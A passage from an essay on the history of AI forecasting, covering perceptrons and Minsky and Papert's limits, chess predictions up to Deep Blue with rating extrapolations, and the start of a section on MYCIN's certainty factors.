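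A perceptron learns by changing the weights that lead into the response unit. The rule that became standard changes them only when the unit gives a wrong answer. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule raises the weight of every input that was on. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule lowers those weights. The full rule also adjusts the threshold. Suppose a unit should output 1 when at least one of two inputs is on, and it starts with weights w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 0.6 and threshold t = 0.5. When only the first input is on, the sum is 0.2, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. Adding 0.4 to w1 fixes this, and the unit now gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

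In 1958 Rosenblatt mostly analysed versions of the perceptron in which active units gained strength whether or not the answer was right. His laboratory later built the Mark I, which stored its weights in dials that motors turned only after a wrong answer. It had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) reports that the Mark I distinguished squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy, and the letter X from E without error after 20 training examples.

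Stein's *Neural Networks* dates Rosenblatt's proof of the perceptron convergence theorem to 1962. The theorem guarantees that the perceptron's learning rule will, after a finite number of corrections, find weights that get every example right, but only if such weights exist.

### "Walk, talk, see, write"

At an Office of Naval Research press conference in Washington on 7 July 1958, Rosenblatt demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 computer. The New York Times reported, in a sentence that Mitchell quotes, that the Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

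The newspaper attributed the expectation to the Navy, not to Rosenblatt. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* credits him with a weaker claim, that "it would be possible to build brains" that were conscious and reproduced themselves on an assembly line. He could believe this without expecting the perceptron itself to become such a brain.

Rosenblatt's own writing in 1958 was bold in some places and careful in others. In his laboratory's magazine, he announced a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" and, according to the article's subtitle, respond "like the human mind" (Rosenblatt, 1958). He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed an automatic speech translator one stage further off, and automatic pilots and robot passengers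 for space flights later still. He did not list walking or consciousness. He added that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, and that he expected no practical applications in the immediate future.

Rosenblatt was franker about the limits in his technical paper, which reached its journal more than two months before the press conference. A perceptron could learn to follow the command "Name the object on the left", but "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard because it required recognizing a relation between two objects. He wrote that speech and thinking seemed to require "some system, more advanced in principle".

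Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, compared the reporters of 1958 to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that the perceptron was primarily a model for studying the brain, and he considered a "self concept" too remote from existing perceptrons to discuss. But his magazine article had invited some of the excitement by printing diagrams of a brain and a perceptron together and crediting the perceptron with the same functions of sensing, recognition and memory as the brain. *Perceptron*, Open Book Collective's description of a book about the machine, holds the funders, the press and the inventor all responsible for overselling it, which seems fair.

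### From neuron-like parts to a mind

The word "embryo" in the Times forecast suggests the reasoning behind it. An embryo develops the usual adult abilities without anyone adding walking or speech separately. The perceptron had simple connected units that changed with experience, as a brain does, so it too would supposedly come to do what brains do. This is projection of linked abilities, based here on a similarity of structure. The newspaper did not state this assumption, but it can be inferred because nothing else connects telling squares from circles with walking or being conscious.

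Rosenblatt had a better basis for his narrower forecasts. He calculated from the wiring that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two answers would classify a new square or circle correctly with probability 0.85 after training on 100 of each. The calculation holds whether or not brains work that way. His theory covered any classes of shapes that met certain conditions of similarity, and he expected letters and types of aircraft to meet them. He listed speech and faces as problems still to be studied.

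I. J. Good made a more serious version of the argument from structure in a 1959 report that discussed Rosenblatt's work. He observed that it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within a century at all. That put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989, but no such brain appeared.

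Good's premise is reasonable, since a sufficiently exact copy of a brain should do what the brain does. The perceptron was nowhere near one. It had hundreds or thousands of association units where, by Rosenblatt's figure, a human brain has ten billion nerve cells, and it replaced the brain's unknown wiring with random connections. (Later forecasters tried to calculate how much computing power a brain-like machine would need.)

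### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The best-known limit on these machines concerns a tiny problem called exclusive-or: output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Both inputs off, output 0: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first input on, output 1: w1 > t
- Only the second input on, output 1: w2 > t
- Both inputs on, output 0: w1 + w2 ≤ t

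Adding w1 > t to w2 > t gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t. This contradicts the requirement that w1 + w2 ≤ t, so no choice of weights and threshold works, and the learning rule will never converge.

A second layer solves the problem. Unit A outputs 1 when x1 + x2 > 0.5, meaning at least one input is on. Unit B outputs 1 when x1 + x2 > 1.5, meaning both are on. A final unit then outputs 1 when A − B > 0.5.

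| x1 | x2 | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rosenblatt's perceptron already had a layer of association units between the retina and the response, so it could compute exclusive-or if units like A and B happened to be among them. But in his basic design the connections into that layer were random and fixed, and learning changed only the connections from it to the response.

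### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) took the middle layer into account. Their perceptron computes many separate features of a picture and then takes a weighted vote. They asked how much of the picture a single feature has to cover.

To tell whether the number of black points in a pattern is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on every point. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of course notes, calls this parity theorem the most important result in Minsky and Papert's book. Exclusive-or is the parity problem with two points.

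Another theorem shows that a perceptron cannot reliably tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each feature it uses covers only a small region. In the proof, the figure is too long for any feature to cover both ends, and each end can have either of two shapes. The figure starts out disconnected. Changing either end alone connects it, but changing both leaves it disconnected. To classify the figure correctly after a single change, the perceptron must have a vote above the threshold, so each change must raise the vote. Changing both ends adds the two increases together, so the vote rises higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classes the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the two ends as the inputs.

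Features scattered over the whole picture don't help much unless each depends on a very large number of points. On a grid of 100 by 100 points with the edges joined up, some would have to depend on many hundreds. Minsky and Papert also showed that certain patterns require weights of vastly different sizes, or a learning time that grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. They found little reassurance in the convergence theorem, since a machine with finitely many settings could also find a correct one by trying them all.

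In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved much less about networks in which several layers learn than about single-layer ones. Near the end of the book they judged that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", because they saw no reason why its attractive features, such as the convergence theorem, should carry over. They presented this as an intuition and called for research to confirm or reject it.

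In a review quoted in *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), the mathematician H. D. Block admired the mathematics in *Perceptrons* but objected that the book used the word "perceptron" for only "a restricted subset" of the machines the name covered. Block had worked closely with Rosenblatt and was hardly neutral, but his objection is correct, because Rosenblatt's 1962 book has whole chapters on perceptrons with more layers and with feedback.

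### How a limit on one layer became a verdict on networks

Many researchers treated the intuition as if it were one of the theorems. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In between, the official view was that the approach had to be abandoned. In a later article, Olazaran attributes that view to the growing authority of symbolic AI, the rival approach, which programmed machines to manipulate symbols by rules. Money for neural-network research "soon dwindled to almost nothing" after the book appeared, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser cites.

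The book was probably not the only cause. Minsky and Papert reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, generally with disappointing results. The machines handled simple problems but did much worse on harder ones, and making them bigger usually helped little. Computing was also expensive. A commenter on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that early neural-network hardware would have used unaffordable amounts of silicon. Liu, who wrote the essay, replied by asking whether a network of some 20,000 weights would really have been uneconomical even in the 1960s, and pointed to the successes of neural networks in the 1990s. If Liu is right, the lack of a good training method mattered more than the cost.

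Rosenblatt had looked for such a method. His 1962 book contains a section on "back-propagating error correction", followed by simulations. But his units switched abruptly between off and on, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect on the answer and didn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

Backpropagation in its modern form uses units whose output changes smoothly. After each example, it works backward from the output layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. This lets the middle layers learn features like A and B instead of depending on luck. Several people had worked out versions of the method earlier, but David Rumelhart and his colleagues made it widely known in 1986. It has no general guarantee of finding the best weights, so Minsky and Papert had been right to doubt that the convergence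 theorem would carry over, but the networks proved useful anyway.

### Did the pessimists project?

Minsky and Papert's theorems concern sums and shapes, and assume nothing about people. Their doubts about adding layers came from the mathematics of simpler machines. They answered the objection that humans are general-purpose learners by saying that human brains have far more built-in structure than a perceptron, and that people still need years to mature. That argument is about what any system needs in order to learn. They also warned against the brain analogy, and traced the perceptron's popularity to an image of the brain as a loose, random network of simple parts. By the test for old forecasts, their pessimism did not depend on assuming that machines are like people.

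Some of their readers may have projected. Anyone who dismissed networks because human thought consists of manipulating symbols was assuming that machines must think the same way, which is projection of method. But Olazaran's explanation emphasizes funding and authority more than this argument, so it is at best an inference that the field as a whole made this assumption. The plainer explanation is that people mistook a limit on one design for a limit on every related design. A year before the book appeared, Papert had accused Dreyfus of much the same mistake.

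### What today's networks owe to the brain

Many features of modern networks come from the brain analogy, including simple units joined by weighted connections, learning by changing those weights, and memory spread over many units. Mitchell calls these networks "loosely inspired by the brain, but with vast differences". Backpropagation came from calculus, and researchers still dispute whether brains do anything similar.

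The neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on fairly simple problems but did not scale to complex ones. Mitchell credits the rise of neural networks after about 2010 to huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Networks have since done most of the tasks Rosenblatt listed in 1958, including reading handwriting, obeying spoken commands, translating speech and summarizing scientific papers.

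The inference from brain-like parts to brain-like abilities remains unsound despite these successes. A network of 1990 resembled a brain about as closely as one of 2012 did, yet it could do far less, so a forecaster could not have used the resemblance to predict which abilities would come or when. Most children learn to walk, talk and write within a few years of one another. Machines learned to write fluent prose from enormous amounts of text, while walking robots needed motors, balance sensors and training of their own.

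## Chess, 1958 to 1997

Forecasts about chess are easier to check than forecasts about vision or conversation, because a match against the world champion has a clear result. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, winning a six-game match by 3½ points to 2½. The earliest well-known forecast was that this would happen by 1967, and some later forecasts were that it never would.

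### Simon and Newell's ten years

In a 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the following year, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his reasons. One computer already designed small electric motors, another played a fair game of checkers, several were programmed with "the rudiments of chess", and one at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon based his forecast on these programs and on the pace of research.

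Simon took a few early successes and assumed that progress would continue at the same speed, but he had no measurements of that speed. Knowing the rudiments of a game is little evidence of how close a program is to the champion. His reasoning did not compare machines with people, so the human-like assumption is absent by the test for old forecasts, but the forecast was still wrong by thirty years.

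An assumption about human methods may have influenced how Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote their chess program. According to Dr. Dobb's, the program was meant to imitate the play of human grandmasters, and it needed more than an hour for each move.

Simon stood by the forecast. In an exchange of emails titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called his four predictions of 1957 "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. This verdict was generous, since he had predicted that the chess forecast would come true within ten years and it took forty.

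### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that McCarthy took half of the bet and their host, Donald Michie, took the other half.

At least one later history names Newell as Levy's opponent. Levy himself named McCarthy, Michie, Seymour Papert and the chess programmer Edward Kozdrowicki in a letter of February 1979, which Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reproduces. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled that Papert and Kozdrowicki had each added £250 and that Michie had later doubled his share, bringing the total to £1,250. Levy earned £895 a year when he made the first bet. All of his opponents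 except Kozdrowicki paid him.

Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978, by 3½ to 1½ against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day. He exploited a weakness that programmers call the horizon effect. For example, a program that searches four moves ahead may calculate that it will lose a knight. If giving up a pawn delays that loss to the fifth move, the search no longer detects it, so the program gives up the pawn and then loses the knight as well. Levy avoided short-term tactics and made quiet moves whose benefits lay beyond the program's search depth. Levy (1978) described this as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". He lost the fourth game, in which he tried to out-calculate the program instead.

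Levy's reasons for betting are known only from later recollections. In 2005 he recalled thinking that McCarthy did not realise "how much there is in chess". He also recalled easily beating an MIT program a few weeks before the bet. That win was good evidence of how well programs played in 1968, and it would have justified the bet without any theory of human thought.

In 1973 he went much further, doubting that a program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before the end of the century, and writing that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". He soon changed his mind. At a tournament in Stockholm in 1974, he told the audience he would be very surprised if a program gave up a piece for a merely positional advantage, and the program then did so. By November 1978 he thought the world champion might well be a computer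 "within a decade or two", or between 1988 and 1998.

Levy's reasoning for this later forecast is unusual because he thought that people and programs played chess in completely different ways but did not conclude that the programs' way had to fail. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints a 1979 interview in which he said that good strategy takes "a kind of undefinable sixth sense" and that programs lacked it. A master looked at perhaps fifty positions before a move, and a program at up to two million. Levy said that the human knows what he is doing and the computer doesn't, but he still expected "sheer force of computer power" to defeat the best players.

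McCarthy had assumed more than Levy about how a winning program would work. According to Levy, McCarthy wrote when he sent his cheque that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, and that he was sorry all the real progress had come from programs that examined huge numbers of positions in a fairly stupid way. McCarthy was an optimist who projected a human method onto machines, but this probably did not cause his error, since programs using the other method did not beat Levy in time either. Levy did not lose a match to a program until 1989, when Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0.

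Levy also bet on smaller questions, and these bets show how a new method can make a forecast wrong. In 1974 he bet one program's developers $100 that they could not make it play the ending of rook and pawn against rook perfectly within a year. He won, but he made a similar bet with a Soviet programmer in 1977 and lost a case of Scotch about a year later. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who heard Levy on the subject in 1974, recalled his objecting that the ending required looking too many moves ahead. Thompson's solution was to have a computer work out the result of every possible position in advance and store it in a table, so that the program could look up the answer during the game instead of searching ahead. Levy's objection was right about the programs he knew, so his mistake did not depend on comparing machines to people.

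### Dreyfus and Hofstadter

Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. His opponents welcomed the result, but he had been describing the programs of 1965, and he had not included chess in the area he declared intractable for computers. His general case against AI drew on the way chess players notice a promising part of the board before they calculate. One can infer from it that programs without this human ability would stay weak, which would be projection of method. His other reason, that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially, concerns computation alone. That growth was a real obstacle and kept programs below the champion for another thirty years.

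In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than chess programs, and as temperamental as people. Asked to play, such a program might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

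According to Reilly's *Deep Blue*, Hofstadter's reason was that masters see the board in "chunks", meaningful groups of pieces, and that this counts for more than a computer's ability to see further ahead. This is a sound description of human masters. Hofstadter then assumed that a machine would need the same ability (projection of method), that the ability would come with general intelligence (linked abilities), and that an intelligent machine would get bored (motives). The forecast depends entirely on the first two assumptions, so projection clearly caused the error here. Hofstadter was more cautious than most of the forecasters, though, and labelled his answer "speculation".

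Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* between Kasparov's two matches with Deep Blue. In it, he called Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved. He thought he remembered finding it far-fetched in 1979, but allowed that his memory might be distorted by hindsight. He also defended the idea behind it. Kasparov had won the first match, in 1996, by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak, and Davis took this ability to reason at a higher level to be Hofstadter's real subject. That is a fair account of what people can do, but the forecast was still wrong, because the next version of Deep Blue won the second match without that ability.

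### "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!"

In 1984, a panel at a computing conference still could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. That year Levy won all four games of a match against Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, though he thought one might have been a forfeit. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that a machine would beat the best human player, and without the panellists' arguments nobody can tell whether any of them were projecting.

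Chess History's *Chess and Computers* translates a 1989 interview in which a French magazine asked Kasparov whether a computer would be world champion one day. Two leading grandmasters had just lost to computers. "Ridiculous!" Kasparov answered. He said that a machine would always remain a tool to help players prepare, and that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview.

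Kasparov explicitly treated winning at chess, writing a novel and asking good questions as products of one intelligence, so that a machine without it could do none of them. He projected the human link between these abilities onto machines. Without that link, a machine's inability to write poetry is no evidence about how well it plays chess.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* that Garry Kasparov pictured chess computers as following rigid rules. His remark that a machine "will always remain a machine" fits that guess, but the case against his forecast doesn't depend on it. A better argument, which he did not use in the interview, was that he was much stronger than any computer. Later in 1989 he won both his games against Deep Thought quite easily. Those wins supported a forecast that computers would not beat him for some years, but not that they never would.

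### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by search and evaluation. It searched through the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. An evaluation function scored each position reached at that depth, and the program worked backward from these scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

Suppose a program playing White is choosing between two moves and measures advantage in pawns. After the first move, Black has two replies, which leave White ahead by 3 or by 1. Black will choose the second, so the move is worth +1. After White's other move, the program finds a reply that leaves White 2 behind. It can drop this move without examining Black's other replies, because they cannot make the move worth more than −2, and White already has a move worth +1. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning.

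The shortcut can nearly double how far ahead a machine looks. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means examining about 35^*d* positions. With ideal pruning, the number falls to roughly 2 × 35^(*d*/2) when *d* is even. At 200 million positions per second, a machine examines 36 billion in three minutes. That is enough to look between six and seven half-moves ahead without pruning, and more than twelve with ideal pruning.

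Deep Blue examined an average of 200 million positions per second, according to its chief designer, Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. Yudkowsky and Soares give two billion, which is ten times too high and exceeds the machine's theoretical maximum of 1.2 billion (480 chess chips, each examining at most 2.5 million positions per second). Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that a human champion examines two positions per second.

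Each chip generated moves, controlled part of the search and evaluated positions. It calculated the largest parts of the score first, in a single clock cycle. If these showed that the position was too good or too bad to affect the choice of move, the chip skipped the smaller parts. Otherwise it calculated them over another eleven cycles, one column of the board at a time.

Feng-hsiung Hsu recounts in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that he had once wanted to see what would happen if Belle, an earlier chess machine, were a thousand times faster. He came to think that speed alone might not be enough. Deep Thought could compete with grandmasters in tournaments but not in long matches, where they could learn its weaknesses and "drive a truck thru the gaping holes". For Deep Blue, the team therefore tried to build in every evaluation rule found in chess books, added rules against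 every known weakness of computers, and left room to connect extra hardware if new weaknesses appeared. Deep Blue thus combined calculation with a good deal of human chess knowledge, which its designers had encoded as numbers.

### The pawn sacrifice

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. In the first game, which he lost, the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. The sacrifice opened up the board and left Kasparov with scattered pawns and an exposed king. He wrote afterwards in *Time* that it was "a wonderful and extremely human move", one he might have played himself. He had believed that a computer would never play such a move, because it could not understand the long-term effects of changing the pawn structure. He felt that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table.

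Kasparov reported in the same article that he later learned Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would win the pawn back six moves later. It had found the particular moves by which White could exploit the scattered pawns and exposed king, rather than judging that these weaknesses were worth a pawn. A human player cannot calculate all these lines, so he relies on a feeling, drawn from many similar experiences, that the position is promising. If the feeling is accurate, that is because such positions often lead to concrete gains. A deep enough search finds those gains directly, so it can lead to the same good move as a human player's intuition.

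Levy had argued in 1979 that spectacular sacrifices impress spectators, who expect them only from strong players, but are "the easiest things for a program to do" if the reward comes within a few moves.

Kasparov won the 1996 match by avoiding positions that gave the computer anything definite to calculate, which left it playing without a plan. He concluded that its intelligence was inefficient and inflexible and that he had "a few years left", but he lost the rematch fifteen months later. The weakness he had found was real in 1996, but he was wrong to think it would last. He also still took a humanlike move as a sign of a human mind. During the second game of the 1997 match, the machine's play again struck him as so deep that he suggested human players had intervened, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* recounts.

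### Drawing a line through the ratings

Some forecasters ignored the question of what chess requires and looked at results. They used Elo ratings, which turn results into a number for playing strength. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score for A in one game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player rated 200 points higher expects 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher expects 0.91.

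The Elo formula can also convert a match score into a rating lead. Levy scored 3½ out of 5 in 1978, or 0.7 per game, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points. He thought his real lead was at least 200, because he had lost the fourth game by taking deliberate risks. Deep Blue's score in 1997 corresponds to a lead of only 58 points over Kasparov, and six games are far too few to measure such a small difference.

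To forecast a champion machine, one plots the best programs' ratings against time and extends the line. Three ratings on the American scale are enough to show how this works:

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,000 |
| 1989 | Hitech | 2,400 |

The first figure comes from a chart in Moravec's *Figure from ROBOT* (1998). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) could not find the chart's sources, so the figure is rough. The second is an estimate that Levy accepted in his oral history. The third is the mark that Hitech, a Carnegie Mellon University program, had passed by about the end of 1989.

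The best-fit line through these data points rises by 51 rating points a year and stands at 2,464 in 1989. Kasparov had an international rating of about 2,800 in 1990, which is about 2,950 on the American scale by Levy's rule of thumb that American ratings were some 150 points higher. At 51 points a year, the line would cover the remaining 486 points in nine and a half years and reach Kasparov's rating in the middle of 1998. Deep Blue beat him about a year earlier.

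This result is partly luck. If Chess 4.7 really played at a 2,300 level, as other remarks by Levy suggest, the date moves to late 1995. A line through just the last two points does not reach 2,950 until 2004. The target is also disputable, because a machine can win a match before it is reliably the better player. AI Impacts estimates that programs on ordinary computers did not overtake the best human rating until 2006.

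There was nevertheless good reason to expect a fairly straight line. The number of positions grows exponentially with search depth, but computers were also getting exponentially faster, so the depth they could reach grew steadily. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) preserves a March 1993 internet discussion in which one contributor valued an extra half-move at about 200 rating points and noted that a fourfold increase in speed was not quite enough to gain one. That makes a doubling of speed worth a little under 100 points. Moravec's figures agree reasonably well. Over forty years, machines came to explore ten million times as many lines of play, or about 23 doublings, and gained 1,900 points, which is about 80 per doubling. Better programming accounts for some of that gain.

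### Who came closest

In 1986, Levy drew a line through computer chess ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended it, reaching the world champion's level in 1994. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the computer world championship estimated when a computer would reach that level. The average was 2005, excluding those who answered "never". Hsu guessed 1994, and Levy guessed 2014, twenty years later than the date from his own graph.

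In a 1990 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when a computer would become chess champion, based on how many moves ahead it would have to look and how fast computers were improving. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, which appeared after Deep Blue's victory, gives his date as 1998, though others quote the book as saying "by the year 2000". Both dates are close, but the later one is safer to use because a summary written after the event may make a forecast look more accurate than it was.

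Views in the 1993 discussion varied more widely. Paul Hsieh expected a machine to win in about 1996 but was willing to bet that it would not be Deep Blue, because its predecessor was "just a machine and you can tell" from its play. He preferred a commercial program whose play, he thought, went beyond tactics. His date was nearly right, but he misjudged Deep Blue for much the same reason Kasparov did.

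Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000 in the 1989 survey and now moved his estimate to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years on the problem of the isolated passed pawn, which wins some games and loses others. He could usually tell which, but his program could neither judge this nor search far enough to calculate it. He thought that programs already searched well enough but lacked knowledge. Hyatt compared his program with himself, but this is hardly projection, because his evidence was the program's actual failures. He was right that knowledge was lacking, as Hsu's long list of added evaluation rules confirms, but he overestimated how long it would take to add enough of it to a machine that also searched much faster.

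Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of such predictions, asking who had been nearly right and by what margin. He compared the guesses with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on rating gains per year, and placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players. Measured against 1997, the margins of the main forecasts are these:

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast for a machine champion | Error |
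|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Levy | 1973 | science fiction | wrong |
| Levy | 1978 | 1988–1998 | within the range |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | never by a pure chess program | wrong |
| Levy's rating graph | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Kasparov | 1989 | never | wrong |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Average of 1989 survey | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years too late |
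| Levy's own guess | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | 1998 or 2000 | 1 to 3 years too late |
| Hsieh | 1993 | about 1996 | 1 year too early |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

The two forecasts here based on measured trends missed by three years at most, but that is a small sample, and people may remember them because they came out well. With the same knowledge of chess and computers, Levy did much better when he extrapolated a trend than when he relied on his own judgment. Simon and Newell's forecast had the largest error of those that gave a date. They based it on an impression of rapid progress, before there were enough ratings to establish a trend.

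### The core of intelligence

The founders of AI cared about chess because they expected it to lead to something bigger. Shannon admitted in 1949 that the problem had no practical importance, but hoped that it would serve "as a wedge in attacking other problems". Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". These optimists were also projecting linked human abilities onto machines. They presumed that because strong human players have to plan, judge and learn, a machine that played strong chess would show how to do these things in general.

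Deep Blue did not fulfill this hope. Davis pointed out that it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, and wrote, "All that it can do is to generate a next move of extraordinary quality." The methods that made it strong, such as pruning and special chips, helped with other games and some search problems but explained little about how people think or how to make a machine converse.

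Some researchers blamed the way their field had pursued chess. Thompson (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, mentions the hope that the board game Go would succeed where chess had failed and become the "Drosophila of artificial intelligence", a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. After programs had reached champion level, McCarthy proposed severely limiting their computation in tournaments, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. Both rested on the founders' belief that a game could teach something general about intelligence, as long as brute force could not win it.

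After the first match in 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a chess player can bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

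## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, 1970 to 1995

During the 1970s many researchers stopped looking for one general method of thinking and built expert systems, which apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was their best-known advocate. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled the founders' hope that chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligence. They wrote, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that it was no use saying now that somebody should have noticed "all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise not exceptional". An expert system was supposed to do only one job, which ought to have protected forecasters from repeating the mistake.

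### From a rule to a prescription

The most famous expert system was MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, counted 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives Rule 036 as a typical one. In plain words:

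- **If** the organism is gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen),
- **then** there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion.

MYCIN worked backward from its goal. Rule 060 lists five drugs to choose from if the organism is *Bacteroides*. Applying it required the organism's identity, so the program collected every rule with a conclusion about identity, including Rule 036. That rule required the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen. If no other rule supplied these facts, the program prompted the doctor for them. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, and WHY again to see the rule behind that one.

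Several rules can support the same conclusion. A short introduction titled *MYCIN* gives Rule 050, which also points to *Bacteroides*, with a factor of 0.7. It applies when the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample comes from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut. When two factors X and Y are both positive, the program combines them as

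X + Y(1 − X).

For Rules 036 and 050, this gives 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. The second rule removes 70% of the doubt left by the first, so the total can approach 1 but never exceed it.

A rule counts for less if the doctor is unsure of the facts. The program multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. In van Melle's sample consultation, the doctor names the gut as the point of entry with a certainty of 6 out of 10. Rule 050 would contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the two rules together would give 0.77.

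This arithmetic gives wrong results when pieces of evidence are connected. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people have died in a nuclear accident. If all three reports come from one source, they provide little more evidence than one report, but the formula counts them as three separate pieces of evidence.

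Heckerman's other example is a burglar alarm. A ringing alarm suggests a burglary (0.99), an earthquake can set the alarm off (0.95), and a radio newscast makes the earthquake almost certain (0.9998). Multiplying these factors along the chain makes the news of an earthquake count as evidence of 0.94 for a burglary. A person would conclude the opposite, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

MYCIN's advice depended little on the exact values of its certainty factors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers, reports a 1979 test on ten meningitis cases in which two members of the group rounded every factor to 0, 0.5 or 1. The recommended treatment changed in only three cases.

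According to the same chapter, an adviser asked early on whether the team was modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. The developers replied that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that made good decisions and that doctors could follow. They took their rules from human experts but did not assume the program had to reason like them.

### MYCIN against the specialists

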